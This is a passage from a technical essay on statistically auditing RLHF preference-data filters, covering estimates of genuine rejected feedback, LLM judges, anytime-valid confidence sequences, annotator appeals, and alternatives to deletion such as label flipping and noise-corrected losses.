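$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

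Suppose the developer measures the auditors' error rates on 100 items that a careful panel has judged genuine and 100 it has judged mistaken. The interval around the 25% estimate then runs from about 17 to 33%, compared with 21 to 30% for perfect auditors. Auditing more rejections reduces only the audit's sampling error. Even an unlimited audit would leave a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, because 200 items are too few to estimate the auditors' error rates precisely.

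When very few of the rejections are genuine, auditors' mistakes can outnumber them. Auditors with a 10% error rate would call about 30 of 300 rejections genuine even if none were, so they would almost certainly not produce the clean result in the table. If they happened to call only 8% genuine, the formula would return −2.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, set such negative estimates to zero. To allow for items that belong together, it calculated its intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole papers instead of single pairs. A developer could likewise redraw whole annotators.

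The correction also assumes that auditors are as accurate on the audited items as on the items used to measure their errors. This is doubtful if the panel settled only easy cases, because a filter's rejections include many hard ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) studies when corrected estimates become biased or even rank two systems in the wrong order. For example, suppose a developer compares two filters and corrects for a 10% auditor error rate in both. Of the first filter's rejections, 25% are genuine, and the auditors err 5% of the time. The second filter rejects harder items. Of these, 20% are genuine, and the auditors err 20% of the time. The corrected estimates are 22% for the first filter and 27.5% for the second, so the better filter looks worse. The panel should therefore settle a random subset of each filter's own rejections.

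If nobody has measured the auditors' errors, the developer can't determine the true share from a single verdict per item, however many items it audits. Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that the developer then needs repeated judgements, expert adjudication or further assumptions.

### When a language model saves labour

A developer could instead have a language model judge all 16,000 rejections, and use people only to measure the model's error rates. The correction formula then converts the model's verdicts into an estimate. Choi and colleagues compare this with direct human auditing. If running the model costs nothing and people check the best mix of genuine and mistaken items, the ratio of human labels needed with the model to those needed without it is

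$$\frac{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\right]^2}{\theta(1-\theta)(s-f)^2}$$

where *s* and *f* now describe the model's errors. If 25% of the rejections are genuine and the model errs 10% of the time in both directions, the ratio is 0.75, so 300 human labels do the work of 400. If the model errs 20% of the time, the developer needs about 950. The break-even point is an error rate of about 12%.

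A test of the idea used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, using the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it would have done so in none. Even in those six pairs, the saving would have covered the cost of running the judge only if each human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

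An accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct auditing. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate while providing no information. Similarly, in the filter example, a judge that called every rejection mistaken would be right 75% of the time.

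Comparisons of AI responses are probably even less favourable. When three language models arbitrated flagged comparisons from HH-RLHF, each pair of models agreed on only 60 to 68% of them. If each comparison has a correct verdict, at least one model in each pair was wrong at least 16% of the time, above the break-even rate in the example.

A developer who wants to replace human auditors with a model can first test the model against them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people, after a correction that limits the false discovery rate across these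 comparisons. On nine of the paper's ten data sets, at least one of the six models passed.

The standard version of this test rewards agreement with other annotators. It suits a pipeline that defines mistakes by majority vote, but a model could pass while wrongly marking every sincere minority choice as a mistake. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variation that gives more weight to minority opinions.

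### Auditing some items more often than others

A developer may want to know more about one part of the data. In the earlier example, 1,200 of the 2,000 borderline rejections are genuine, as are 2,800 of the other 14,000. A random sample of 400 rejections would include only about 50 borderline ones, too few to decide whether to move the threshold. The developer therefore audits 200 from each part.

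| Rejections | Number | Audited | Chance of an audit | Found genuine | Weight | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 2,000 | 200 | 1 in 10 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Others | 14,000 | 200 | 1 in 70 | 40 | 70 | 2,800 |

Dividing the 160 genuine items by 400 would give 40%, which is far too high because borderline items are overrepresented. Weighting each audited item by one divided by its chance of being audited corrects this. The estimated number of genuine items is then 4,000, or 25% of the rejections. The margin for the whole batch grows from about 4 to 5 percentage points, but the developer now knows the genuine share of borderline items to within about 7 points.

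The same method works for small groups of annotators. In the earlier example where one group lost 32% of its genuine feedback, a random sample of 400 accepted comparisons would include only about 26 of that group's genuine comparisons. Sampling the group more heavily would give a usable estimate of its false rejection rate, and the weights would keep the overall estimate correct.

Every item needs some chance of being audited. If auditors never see the rejections with the most extreme scores, no weighting can make up for the gap, and those rejections may include corrections of a fault that the filter shares with the model. If an item's chance is very small, a single verdict can swing the estimate, because an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 items when it is selected. The developer should therefore set a minimum chance, such as 1 in 100.

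To get a precise overall figure, it helps to group the items by score and sample each group in proportion to its size. The scores needn't be accurate probabilities, since they only sort items into groups. Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 200 human labels, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points with proportional sampling, whereas simple random sampling would have given about 2.8. Auditing the same number of answers in every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because it wasted labels on tiny groups.

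### Checking the results before the audit ends

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the developer calculates it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. If the developer recalculates it at ten equally spaced points as the sample grows, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. A developer who stops the audit as soon as the filter looks good enough will therefore declare too many bad filters safe.

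A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each new item, and the chance that any of them misses the true value is at most 5%, so the developer can check it at any time and stop for any reason.

One way to construct a confidence sequence uses the betting idea behind e-values. To test whether 10% of the rejections are genuine, a gambler starts with $1, which is multiplied by 2.8 whenever the auditors find a genuine item and by 0.8 whenever they find a mistaken one. If the true share is 10%, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, so the developer can rule out 10% if it does. If the true share is 25%, reaching $20 takes about 40 audits on average. The confidence sequence consists of all the shares that such bets haven't ruled out.

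Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine confidence sequences with unequal sampling and language-model judges. Their method, AAELI, has models judge every item and people judge a random selection. At its core is a standard formula in which item *i* contributes

$$f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - f_i)$$

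to the average. Here $f_i$ is a prediction of the human verdict, $\pi_i$ is the chance of an audit, $R_i$ is 1 if people audit the item and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is their verdict (1 for genuine, 0 for mistaken).

Suppose the prediction for a genuine item is 0.2 and its chance of an audit is 10%. The item contributes 0.2 if nobody audits it and 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2 if someone does. The average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1, the correct value. Any other prediction would also average 1, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In simulations, the intervals remained valid when all the judges were biased in one direction, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items. This is a major advantage over the correction formula, which needs accurate values for the judge's error rates.

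On data from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, the researchers estimated how often the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people's preferences. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for RASI, the best competing method. It needed 15% and 17% fewer labels on two other data sets, which covered the political leaning of news articles and misinformation in headlines. A filter's false discovery proportion is also an average of yes-or-no verdicts, so AAELI should work for auditing filters too, though the reduction in labels may differ.

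Being able to stop at any time requires more labels. At the observed agreement rate of about 62%, an ordinary random sample of about 360 would give an interval of the same width if the developer calculated it only once. A one-off audit should therefore use a fixed sample. Confidence sequences are worth the extra labels when feedback keeps arriving and someone will monitor the results.

AAELI learns where audits are most useful. The best rule is to audit each item in proportion to how unpredictable the human verdict is, measured by its standard deviation given everything already known about the item. In a simulation, this rule needed about 10% fewer labels than auditing every item at the same rate. Concentrating audits on items where the model judges disagreed was markedly worse than a uniform rate, because models can disagree about items that people find easy and agree on items that people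 disagree about.

Gao and colleagues assume that human verdicts are correct and that the population doesn't change. If the auditors' error rates are known, the developer can apply the correction formula to both ends of the interval. With a 10% error rate, an interval of 25 to 35% becomes about 19 to 31%. The developer should start a new sequence after changing the filter or threshold, because the old verdicts apply to a different set of rejections.

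### Records an audit needs

Audits are possible only if the pipeline keeps enough information:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Rejected items, with the recorded choices | People can't rejudge a comparison that the pipeline has deleted |
| Every item's score, p-value and outcome, and the threshold in force | Recomputing decisions and testing other thresholds |
| The version of the filter and of any model behind it | Tracing which rejections a faulty version made |
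| The origin of the calibration set, including dates, annotators, reviewers and items that reviewers could not settle | Checking whether it resembles the incoming feedback |
| The chosen error rate and its limit, dated before filtering | Revealing whether anyone loosened the limit after seeing the results |
| Each item's chance of an audit | Calculating the weights |
| Appeals and their outcomes | Finding errors that random samples miss |

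Rejected items are worth keeping. Liu and colleagues could test the effect of flipping the comparisons discarded by Skywork AI's pipeline only because they still had them. But feedback from users may contain personal information, so the developer should store it separately from the training data, restrict access and set a date for deleting it.

### Appeals from annotators

Appeals let annotators challenge rejections, which matters most when a rejection costs them pay. To appeal, annotators need to know that their feedback was rejected and why. A reviewer should then judge the pair without seeing the filter's score, and the annotator should judge it again before seeing their earlier choice.

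Appeals can't replace random audits because annotators choose which rejections to contest. Suppose they appeal 500 of the 16,000 rejections and reviewers uphold 350 of the appeals. The 70% success rate is far above the actual false discovery proportion of 25% because people appeal mainly when they are confident. In another pipeline, workers might be too busy or too afraid of losing work to appeal, so a bad filter would attract almost no complaints. The developer should keep appeals out of the audit estimate and examine them for patterns. If most of the 350 successful appeals concern one dialect or topic, the next step is a larger audit of that group.

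### Letting some rejected items through

An audit counts the filter's errors but doesn't measure their effect on training. To measure that, the developer can let a random share of the flagged items into the training data. The choice must be random, because items a person picked as promising would differ from the rest.

Letting through 5% of the 16,000 flagged comparisons adds about 200 genuine comparisons and 600 mistaken ones. The accepted data already contain 8,000 mistakes, so the extra harm is small. These 800 comparisons also help train or test the next filter. With a weight of 20 each, they represent all 16,000, which keeps the next filter from learning only from what the previous one accepted. The developer should not use those weights to train the main model, because they would restore the full influence of the flagged mistakes.

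A 5% share is usually too small to show whether filtering improves the trained model. To measure this, the developer can train some reward models on the accepted data alone and others on the accepted data plus a random half of the flagged items, then test both kinds on verified comparisons. In the HH-RLHF experiment by Song and colleagues, deleting nearly everything the filter had flagged changed accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, while two runs on identical data differed by 0.4 points. If a 0.4-point difference between identical runs is typical, a developer would need roughly 16 runs of each kind to detect a 0.3-point effect reliably.

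A cheaper design uses a single training run. The developer turns the filter off for a random half of the topics, then measures the reward model's accuracy on verified comparisons from each half. The difference will probably understate the filter's effect, because training on one topic also affects the model's accuracy on others. In either design, the test set should include comparisons that involve any fault the filter may share.

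### What laboratories publish and what the law requires

Chalkidis's survey of six model families, which covers documents up to September 2025, gives no figure for how many of the human judgements a company rejected were sound. It found no statement on whether Google filtered preference data for Gemini and Gemma, or whether Alibaba did for Qwen. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes removing duplicates, very long prompts and prompts with personal information, but the survey found nothing further on filtering for GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their early alignment work in detail, then disclosed much less about later models. Companies may still run unpublished internal audits that measure how often their filters reject sound judgements.

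Some research projects disclose more about what they filter out. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, reports removing 38% of its samples: 23% because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific, and 15% because annotators could not agree. Publishing the amounts and reasons is useful, but readers would also need an audit of the 15% to know how much of that disagreement was sincere.

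The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training data, including how they cleaned and filtered it, and to show this documentation to regulators on request. Some openly released models are exempt. The Act doesn't specifically require providers to document the share of rejected feedback that was genuine.

A separate EU directive on platform work, also from 2024, entitles people who work through digital labour platforms to written reasons when an automated system refuses to pay them, and to a review of the decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive could help annotators who lose pay because of a filter, but not chatbot users whose ratings a pipeline silently discards.

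## Rejecting, down-weighting, correcting or asking again

A false rejection removes a genuine comparison from the data only because the filter deletes whatever it rejects. The developer could instead give a suspected comparison less weight, flip the recorded choice, or have someone judge the pair again. In the batch of 100,000 comparisons with 20,000 mistakes, the filter suspects 12,000 mistaken comparisons and 4,000 genuine ones. In the table, a half-weight comparison counts as half a choice.

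| Response to the suspected comparisons | Effect on the 4,000 genuine ones | Sound choices in the data | Mistaken choices in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | None | 80,000 | 20,000 (20%) |
| Delete them | Lost | 76,000 | 8,000 (9.5%) |
| Halve their weight | Weakened | 78,000 | 14,000 (15%) |
| Flip them | Reversed | 88,000 | 12,000 (12%) |
| Ask reviewers who err 10% of the time | Checked | 90,400 | 9,600 (9.6%) |

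Asking again gives the most sound choices, but it takes 16,000 extra judgements.

### Flipping the recorded choice

If each sound choice adds a vote for the better response and each mistaken one takes a vote away, flipping leaves a lead of 76,000 votes and deleting leaves 68,000. By this count, flipping beats deleting whenever most of the suspected choices are mistaken. Deleting makes sense if a mistaken choice does more harm than a sound one does good. If the harm is four times the good, the developer should flip a choice only when it has less than a 20% chance of being sound, keep it when the chance is above 80%, and delete it in between.

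*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested flipping labels on comparisons ranked by the average score difference from ten reward models. A new model trained only on the lowest-ranked comparisons did worse than chance on validation data, but flipping their labels made them useful. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on only 16.4% of the 500 lowest-ranked validation comparisons. If GPT-4 was right, flipping all 500 would correct 418 labels and spoil 82. Among comparisons with an average difference near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator 54.4% of the time, so flipping 500 of those would spoil more labels than it corrected. For ambiguous comparisons, the researchers used label smoothing, which trains the model to prefer the recorded choice with less certainty.

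Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, flipped far more labels. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in two data sets, then flipped every label that contradicted its scores. That was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one language model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, and measured how often each beat a model that had no preference training. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts, chance in the choice of prompts could easily explain the TL;DR gain, but the HH-RLHF gain is too large for that.

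Xu and colleagues infer that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. Even if it did, a large minority of the flips could have been wrong, as with Skywork AI's flipped pairs. Gemini faulted 14.9% of the random HH-RLHF training comparisons that Song and colleagues had it check. If that figure is right, at least 40% of the flips reversed a choice that was not clearly wrong, even if the flips included every real mistake.

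The win rate could also rise for reasons other than corrected mistakes. If people's real preferences split 60 to 40 on some kind of pair, flipping the minority's choices trains the next model as if everyone agreed. That model still picks the popular response, so its average performance doesn't fall, and the more consistent labels may even help it learn. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged each contest. If it tends to favour the same responses as the reward model, flipping people's real preferences towards those responses would raise the win rate too.

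### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A developer can leave every label in place and change the loss. Suppose each response is either good (1) or bad (0), and annotators record the wrong label at known rates, μ for good responses and ν for bad ones. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ be the ordinary losses for the labels 1 and 0. The aim is to find replacement losses $c_1$ and $c_0$ that, averaged over the annotators' errors, equal the ordinary loss on the true label. A good response gets the label 1 with probability 1 − μ and the label 0 with probability μ. Treating bad responses the same way gives two equations:

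$$(1-\mu)\,c_1 + \mu\,c_0 = \ell_1 \qquad\qquad \nu\,c_1 + (1-\nu)\,c_0 = \ell_0$$

Multiplying the first by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtracting, removes $c_0$. The same steps with the roles reversed remove $c_1$, and the solution is

$$c_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu} \qquad\qquad c_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

This works whenever μ and ν add up to less than 1. For example, let μ be 0.2 and ν be 0.1, and suppose the model gives a response an 80% chance of being good. The ordinary losses are 0.223 for the label 1 and 1.609 for the label 0, and the corrected ones are −0.173 and 1.807. If the response is good, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.173) + 0.2 × 1.807 = 0.223, the same as the ordinary loss for the label 1.

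For comparisons, the label 1 can mean that the first response is better. The correction doesn't involve classifying individual choices as mistaken, so it can't falsely reject one. It does make training noisier, because the gap between the two losses grows by a factor of 1/(1 − μ − ν). The factor is 1.7 when annotators err 20% of the time in both directions, and 10 when they err 45% of the time.

Correcting the loss with the wrong error rate can still harm genuine feedback. Suppose people sincerely split 60 to 40 and nobody makes a mistake, but the developer assumes a 20% error rate. The corrected loss then teaches the model a split of 67 to 33, so the minority loses influence even though all its choices stay in the data.

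### Estimating an error rate for each item

Annotators slip more often on some items than others, so *CleanRM* estimates the two rates separately for each item, using a few clean labels:

1. A small network reads a prompt and response and predicts both error rates.
2. The method uses these rates to convert each recorded label into an estimated true label.
3. It adjusts the network until the estimated labels match the clean labels on texts with similar meanings.
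4. It trains the reward model on all the noisy data with the corrected loss.

The researchers turned the scores in three data sets into good-or-bad labels, set 5% aside as clean, and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between items. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

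| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best alternative | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, rejects a set share of the training data, choosing items whose labels contradict those of similar items. CleanRM's lead over SelectiveRM is only weak evidence that correcting beats rejecting, because SelectiveRM had no clean labels to learn from. Several alternatives had lower average absolute errors than CleanRM on every data set.

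The better reward model led to a safer language model. After training with CleanRM's scores, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 0.794 on HarmBench, a test made of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, compared with 0.665 without the correction and 0.749 with TrainRef.

*CleanRM* tests its method only with simulated noise and ratings of single responses, and leaves comparisons to future work. Its proof that the corrected loss is unbiased assumes the error rates are correct, and its argument that the method can find those rates assumes there are clean examples of both labels close to every item. On a rare topic without such examples, the network has no reliable basis for estimating the error rates. If annotators approve 30% of the responses on that topic and make no mistakes, but the network estimates that they wrongly reject 40% of good responses, the reward model will learn that 50% are good,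 treating many correct rejections as mistakes.

### How each method treats a surprising choice

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate error rates for comparisons without any clean labels. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts each rate from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the gap between their scores. It then trains the model to predict the recorded choice, errors included. If *p* is the probability that a person would genuinely make that choice and ε is the error rate, the probability of recording it is

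$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Bukharin and colleagues, who treat mistakes as rare outliers, add a separate correction term to each comparison and penalise large terms. Their formula for the best term implies that no single choice can influence the scores by more than a cap, which the developer sets through the penalty.

These methods all keep a surprising choice in the data but give it very different amounts of influence. Under the ordinary loss, a recorded choice pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gives that choice. The table compares the methods at an error rate of 20%, with the outlier method's cap at 0.5. A negative number means the push favours the other response.

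| Treatment | Push when the scores are level | Push when the chosen response trails by three points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Deleting | 0 | 0 |
| Flipping | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Outlier terms | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FA-DPO | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.83 | 1.29 |

A genuine correction of a fault in the model belongs in the last column. FA-DPO gives it almost no weight, because a slip would also explain the choice. At an estimated error rate of 50%, FA-DPO ignores the choice, and above 50% it trains the model toward the opposite choice, as flipping does. The unbiased correction gives surprising choices more weight, but that includes surprising mistakes, and it relies on many similar comparisons to cancel those out.

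FA-DPO's estimates also need more caution than CleanRM's. *CleanRM* notes that error rates that vary by item generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone. A model that has learned something false may therefore count genuine corrections as errors and estimate too high an error rate.

### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

A developer can use conformal risk control to limit how much weight a filter takes from genuine feedback, by counting the weight each calibration item loses. With 999 calibration items and a 5% limit, the filter can either delete comparisons that score below the 50th lowest calibration score or halve the weight of those that score below the 100th lowest.

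Halving is less efficient at removing mistakes, though. Suppose the scores of genuine and mistaken comparisons are two standard deviations apart. For the same loss of genuine weight, deleting removes 64% of the mistakes, while halving applies to 76% of them and so removes only 38% of their total weight. The advantage of halving is that the most surprising genuine choices keep half their influence.

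Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, also use conformal methods to set weights, but their guarantee applies to sets of plausible answers to a prompt. A set with 80% coverage contains a correct answer at least 80% of the time. They use 100 calibration examples to build one set with 50% coverage and one with 80%, and weight each comparison according to which sets its two answers belong to. If the answers belong to different sets, the weight is the average of the two sets' values.

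The coverage guarantee doesn't establish whether an annotator chose correctly between two answers, and it doesn't limit how much weight genuine choices lose. An annotator may correctly prefer the less bad of two unreliable answers, or an unusual answer that exposes a common error. Chen and colleagues also treat the set with higher coverage as more reliable, which is odd because its looser threshold admits less typical answers.

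The weights improved the trained model's average score in all 18 main tests, by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100. GPT-4o gave the scores, and the preferences came from AI systems, so the tests don't show how well the weights would work on human feedback.

### Certifying labels instead of rejecting them

A pipeline can also reverse the null hypothesis from "the label is sound" to "the label is wrong", and accept a label only on strong evidence that it is right. The error limit then applies to the accepted labels.

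*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* does this for model-produced labels, using a method called Conformal Labeling. The method ranks each label's uncertainty score among the scores of labels known to be wrong, then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) on the resulting p-values. Ordinary BH is far too strict when few labels are wrong, so Conformal Labeling estimates the share of wrong labels from the calibration set and raises the level to compensate. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B got 18% of multiple-choice questions wrong. With a 10% error limit, ordinary BH accepted only 16% of the correct answers. Conformal Labeling accepted 88% of them, and 9.96% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

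In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) certify a language model's verdicts on comparisons. To measure the model's confidence, they prompt it several times with examples of different annotators' choices and average the results. They then test confidence thresholds on 500 human-labelled comparisons, from the strictest to the loosest, and stop when they can no longer be 90% sure that the model agrees with the human majority as often as required. A cheap model judges each comparison first and passes it to a stronger one if it isn't confident enough. If even the strongest model is unsure, the system gives no verdict.

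On data from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 reached only 78% agreement when it judged every comparison. When the threshold was simply the one that just met the target on the calibration data, with no statistical test, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of runs. The models are old, but the guarantee works with any model. The comparisons that the system declined to judge were also harder for people, with an average of 82% of annotators siding with the majority, compared with 90% on the rest.

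Certification protects the trained model from errors in the accepted labels, but it doesn't limit how much genuine feedback is left out. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 human choices are genuine, and a pipeline that certifies choices with a 10% error limit accepts 60,000, of which 6,000 are mistaken. The limit holds, but 26,000 genuine choices are not accepted. If the developer deletes every choice the test doesn't certify, the false rejection rate is 32.5%.

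A certified machine label isn't a sufficient reason to overrule a person either. The 10% error limit covers all the certified labels together, including the many on which the annotator had already made the same choice. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the comparisons it judges, annotators are right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The model and the annotator disagree on 26% of comparisons, and the model is wrong in 31% of those. If annotators are right 95% of the time, the model is wrong in 68% of disagreements.

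### Sending the uncertain middle to people

A developer can combine the two kinds of test. The filter rejects a comparison if it has strong evidence that the choice is mistaken, certifies it if it has strong evidence that the choice is genuine, and sends the rest to people. With scores two standard deviations apart, a 5% limit on false rejections, and a 5% limit on mistakes among the certified choices, the batch divides as follows:

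| Result | Genuine | Mistaken | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 69,000 | 3,600 | Keep |
| Uncertain | 7,000 | 3,600 | Ask people |
| Rejected | 4,000 | 12,800 | Delete, or review if the budget allows |

Without review, uncertain choices stay in the data and rejected ones are removed, so reviewers would find a mistaken choice to fix in 34% of the uncertain group and a genuine choice to restore in 24% of the rejected group. They should start with the uncertain group unless losing a genuine choice is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as keeping a mistaken one. If the budget runs out, the remaining uncertain choices should stay in the data, because the evidence against them was too weak to reject them. With looser limits, the filter's two tests can certify and reject the same choice, and people should review those choices too.

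The *RLTHF* experiments suggest that directing human effort in this way can greatly reduce the amount needed. GPT-4o labelled the comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labels then ranked the comparisons. The method flipped the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly and sent the next most doubtful ones to people. After several rounds, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for only 6% of HH-RLHF. In a smaller test, accuracy was almost unchanged after five rounds without human labels, at 75.7%, but reached 87.7% when they were included.

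These results probably overstate the savings. Xu and colleagues used the flipped data set as the truth, so the simulated annotators' answers always matched a reward model's preferences. Real annotators would sometimes disagree with that model, especially on the doubtful comparisons that the method sends them.

### When to use each response

Deleting feedback suits cases of bots and careless clicking. A random click favours the better response half the time, so flipping it gains nothing. Deleting also works when genuine feedback is plentiful and few of the suspected choices are likely to be rare corrections.

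Flipping suits errors that reliably reverse the choice, such as a software fault that swaps the two responses before saving the answer. A reward model's disagreement isn't enough to justify flipping a choice. The developer should first verify a random sample of the choices they would flip.

A corrected loss is a good choice when slips are common and hard to identify one by one, and when verified labels cover every major topic. It needs many similar comparisons for the errors to average out. Lower weights are a compromise for a team that has few reviewers but doesn't want to exclude any type of feedback completely.

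Asking again is best for small data sets, safety reports, and decisions that affect an annotator's pay. It is the only one of these responses that produces new evidence about whether a particular choice was genuine. But if two annotators sincerely disagree, another judgement won't show that either was mistaken, and the developer should keep both choices.
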